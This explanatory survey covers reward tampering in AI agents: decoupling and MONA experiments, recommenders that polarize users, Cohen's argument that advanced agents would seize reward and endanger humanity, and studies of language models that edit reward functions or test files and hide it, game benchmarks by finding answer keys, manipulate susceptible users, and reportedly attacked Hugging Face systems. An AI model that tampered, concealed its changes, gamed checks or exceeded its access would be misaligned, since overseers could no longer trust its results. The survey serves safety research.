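Approval agents without decoupling already showed much of the improvement over standard learning. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, and these agents tampered only when their route to the apples took them past the blocks. Their approval scores also came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure reward, a much better teacher than the standard agent had. The fair tests of decoupling are therefore the falls from 18% to 6% and from 26% to 12%.

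The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector, a neural network, had caught every case of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over only two training runs per method, or three for standard learning. The approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the small number of runs is probably a lesser weakness than the simulated approval. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could judge, and a person would find it harder to score an action that the agent never carried out. REALab also violates the assumption that corruption is independent of the query, so the proof doesn't fully explain why decoupling worked there.

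### Learning one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the one-step part of this approach in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Training credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

The MONA paper tests its method on sensor tampering in a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and it can score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the blocking move with the extra point that comes later. MONA doesn't credit the move with that point, and the overseer's estimate gives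 the agent no other reason to block the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data released with the original experiment. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The overseer in that experiment had perfect foresight, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with learned models of approval. The best agent trained with these models never scored twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have learned too little to cheat.

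MONA also fails if the overseer's estimates depend on real outcomes. In another experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when the overseer judged the summary itself. The model encoded nationality again when approval was based on having a frozen copy of a model make the decision and scoring the result.

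Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not address single-step cheating, such as a chatbot flattering its user. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Decoupling addresses some of these cases, so the two methods are partly complementary. MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't foresee, and its developers did not recommend it for 2025 systems.

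### When the corrupted channel is a person

Many systems get their feedback from the people they serve, and an agent may find it easier to raise its reward by changing those people than by serving them better. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a reward for each click. For each article, it can pick a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

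The recommender learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not shift a centrist user's preferences in this way, and mostly showed that user centrist articles.

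Some invented numbers show how this can increase total clicks. If the strong-left user's click rate didn't change, 30 left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks. Suppose instead that showing the user 15 right-wing articles first raised their left-wing click rate to 75%. Those articles would get an average of 1.5 clicks and the next 15, all left-wing, would get 11.25, for a total of 12.75.

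The gain from manipulation in the simulation was also modest. A crude alternative earned a similar reward by picking articles at random for the first third of the episode and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learning algorithm kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though there was little to gain. The small gain also suggests that avoiding manipulation might cost a company little. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, basing it loosely on research into social media. The experiment therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find and use such an effect, but it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in real people.

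Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this is not reward tampering, since each click earns the same reward throughout and only the user changes. Whether or not it counts as tampering, several remedies for reward function tampering don't work here. Direct learning and counterfactual rewards, for example, rely on the assumption that the hidden facts about what the user wants have no direct effect on the rest of the world, but in this case those facts determine the clicks.

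In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a way to remove the incentive without deciding what people ought to prefer. They call parts of the world, such as political opinions, "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Designers choose a default, such as a harmless policy, and estimate how the delicate part would have developed under it. The agent then scores its possible actions as if the delicate part had developed that way. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts every path from the agent's action through the user's preferences to the reward.

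With the invented numbers above, the simplest default is that the user's preferences don't change. The recommender would then value the 15 later left-wing articles at the original click rate of 40%, or 6 clicks. The polarizing plan would score 7.5, compared with 12 for showing left-wing articles throughout, so the recommender would have no reason to polarize the user.

The modified agent can still respond to changes that it did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent could push them into a river. A standard agent pushes them in. The modified agent scores the short route as if the person were still there, so it gives that route no value and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes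 the short route.

This method requires a good estimate of what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate for effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Even with the incentive removed, people are safe only if the agent's unplanned side effects on them are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same condition applies to decoupled approval, counterfactual rewards and current-reward-function optimization, which they treat as versions of the same idea.

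It failed in their own test, a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted preferences somewhat. An accurate one shifts them faster, whether or not it has an incentive to, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

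## Do trained AI systems seek reward, and have any tampered with it?

An incentive to tamper matters in practice only if training produces agents that act on it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would act on this incentive, because its data cannot rule out that its goal is the reward signal itself.

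### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. At least two models could then explain the agent's past rewards. Reward equals the number on the box in the "distal" model and the number the camera records in the "proximal" model.

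If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit the data perfectly. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the distal model. Its best plan is now to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering, which is reward-input tampering.

The argument needs six assumptions:

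1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognizes when an experiment is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the distal model vastly more likely than the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
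6. A very advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some invented numbers show how the first four work together. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 per step, gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being right, and expects 1 per step if it controls the camera. To test the models, it gives up 10 steps of reward, or 6. With a million steps left, the expected gain from the test is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000, so the agent runs it. With 100 steps left, the expected gain is at most 0.4, so the agent doesn't run it.

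The last two assumptions make the conclusion drastic. An agent almost certain of maximum reward can still gain by cutting its chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million, and it has no reason to stop spending resources on this. People need some of the same resources, for example to grow food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

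Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer on planet Earth, so the program would never use moves to test which one is true. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would give up too much reward by experimenting. Cohen has also designed a theoretical agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad.

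A simpler fix is to block the camera during training and press a button to tell the agent those rewards don't count. But the agent can then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, which again fits everything it has observed. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too complex for an agent to consider, and would like researchers to study whether this would work.

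### Does training make reward a goal?

Cohen's agent chooses actions to maximize reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training doesn't usually produce agents like that. Turner's essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", deals mainly with policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning most common for language models. These methods use the reward to adjust a network's parameters so that whatever computation led to the reward becomes more likely, and they can do this without ever giving the network the reward as an input.

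Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, and it has a reason not to: pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less trash would reach the bin. Such a robot would behave rather like the current-reward-function agents described earlier, although nobody designed it to.

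Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care about that above everything else.

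When interviewers raised Turner's argument, Cohen replied that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that the agent can interfere with that observation. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

The video-game reply doesn't fully settle the question, because a parent who weighs a baby treats the scale as evidence of the baby's health but doesn't want to rig it. Cohen answers that an agent that "believes reward comes from winning at chess" is the same as one that "just wants to win at chess", and that both descriptions require a strong built-in bias towards the distal model. The disagreement is then largely about the third assumption, which concerns whether training supplies that bias.

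Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, has argued that training will tend to favor models that aim at high ratings over models that aim at honesty. Human graders make mistakes, and when the honest answer differs from the highly rated one, a model that aims at the rating scores better. Turner's red object example has no such difference in scores. A model could still learn a separate bad habit for each type of mistake, but when the tasks are varied, working out what the grader wants is one strategy that helps with all of them.

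Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments. A robot trained from scratch can't think about reward early in training, so training has no such thoughts to reinforce. But a language model has already read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce models that mainly pursue the reward signal.

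The two sides are largely describing different systems. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized planner that pursues reward by definition. Turner describes a trained policy, whose aims depend on what training reinforced. A language model is a trained policy that can also write out long plans, so theory alone doesn't determine whether those plans aim at reward.

### Measuring reward-seeking

As long as a grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on those beliefs. The definition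 covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap in the grader's favor is 50 percentage points. The documents include users' preferences because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers also compare the grader with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with fictional EU laws on coding style.

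Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

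| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents. So the belief that lying is rewarded hardly changed its behavior, while the belief that honesty is rewarded made it mostly honest. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late checkpoint.

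The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. It usually identified the authority that a model had learned to please, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one style test, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

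The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that training on the documents had not worked. The extra training could also have changed the models in unintended ways.

Even so, these results count against the idea that trained policies will be indifferent to reward. They fit Cotra's prediction well but are much weaker evidence about Cohen's. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task undone, but it was still doing what it thought the grader would reward. None of the honesty and style tests measured attempts to take control of the grader.

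### Sycophancy to subterfuge

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the first known case of a language model progressing from milder cheating to reward tampering without any training in tampering. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the earliest, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. They then tested the model in an environment it had not been trained in, where it had access to a version of its own code, including the function that computed its reward.

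The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward function in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Training the model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

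Anthropic concedes that the set-up was artificial. Its researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private space to plan. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same criticism and says the open question is whether models would tamper under natural conditions.

The low rate fits Turner's view better than Cohen's. An agent that planned to maximize reward would presumably have edited the reward function whenever it saw that it could, and this model left it alone more than 99.8% of the time. But the experiment measured only what the model did before any training in the final environment. If it had then been trained there, each successful edit would have earned a high reward, and reinforcement can make even a rare behavior more common.

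### Tampering with tests

Coding tasks make this sort of reinforcement possible, because the reward often comes from automated tests running on a machine that the model can also use. Højmark and colleagues report that Redwood's two models both learned through reinforcement learning to change the files containing the tests. This is reward function tampering, because the tests determined the reward.

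The models may have tampered without wanting reward. If a model happens to edit a test and passes, policy-gradient training makes editing tests more likely, whether or not the model has any concept of reward. Turner's account therefore allows for tampering as a learned habit. But a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why the gpt-oss model also became much more responsive to the grader's preferences in coding style.

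Redwood set out to produce cheating models, but similar behavior has appeared in ordinary training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, a model plans to make a verification function approve everything. The function seems to have been part of the scoring, and if it was, carrying out the plan would be tampering.

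In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that had learned such tricks in the company's own coding environments. According to Rogero, the model became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better than this further training, though nobody fully understands why. A plausible reason is that a model with permission to cheat isn't learning to defy its instructions.

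In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models and the same three exploits as Anthropic. One exploit altered the test report so that failures appeared as passes, which is plainly tampering. Another ended the test run before it could record a failure, which also interferes with the scoring. The third produced an answer that counted as equal to any other. This is closer to gaming, because it exploits the way the test compares answers without changing the test.

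When the instructions described the exploits and included a request not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. When only earlier training documents described the exploits, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two gpt-oss models did not. In some runs, the models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest solution.

The wider misbehavior was less consistent than in Anthropic's study. One Olmo model gave a misaligned response in 65% of trials of a test about framing a colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials of three others. In a run that combined both ways of teaching the exploits, the largest gpt-oss model became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might show the effect more strongly, but they haven't tested any.

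### Why cheating rates are not tampering rates

Most published figures combine all kinds of cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking. In figures that Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when models were asked not to cheat, and 95% when they were asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. The added instructions did little to prevent cheating, but the figures don't separate altering a scorer from getting around it without altering it.

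Most of the best-documented 2026 cases in Rogero's survey are gaming rather than tampering, because the models searched for answers or hidden tests and did not alter the scoring.

| Model and test | What it did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, MirrorCode | Tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, including by obtaining the hidden grading criteria | Mainly gaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | Worked out which test it was taking and sought the answer key, succeeding twice in 18 documented attempts | Gaming |
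| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | Retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful runs | Gaming |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's software tasks | Used its submissions to expose hidden tests | Gaming |

Gaming can be more harmful than tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. If the attack was only meant to get answers, it was gaming, but it did far more damage than tampering with a test file in an isolated environment would.

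### Influencing human feedback

The language-model result closest to feedback tampering comes from a 2024 study by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, who trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. As with the recommender system described earlier, the researchers had built the weakness into their simulated users, but the models found it through training on feedback alone.

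*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can also skew its feedback without misleading anyone. The researchers trained a model to give better answers when it mentioned "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. Another language model then ranked the answers by quality, and the researchers trained the first model further on those rankings. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Human raters also preferred the answers containing the word.

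Despite the paper's title, this is at most a borderline case of tampering. The raters correctly chose the better answers, and the model did not need to try to influence them. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer similar in quality, the bias stopped growing.
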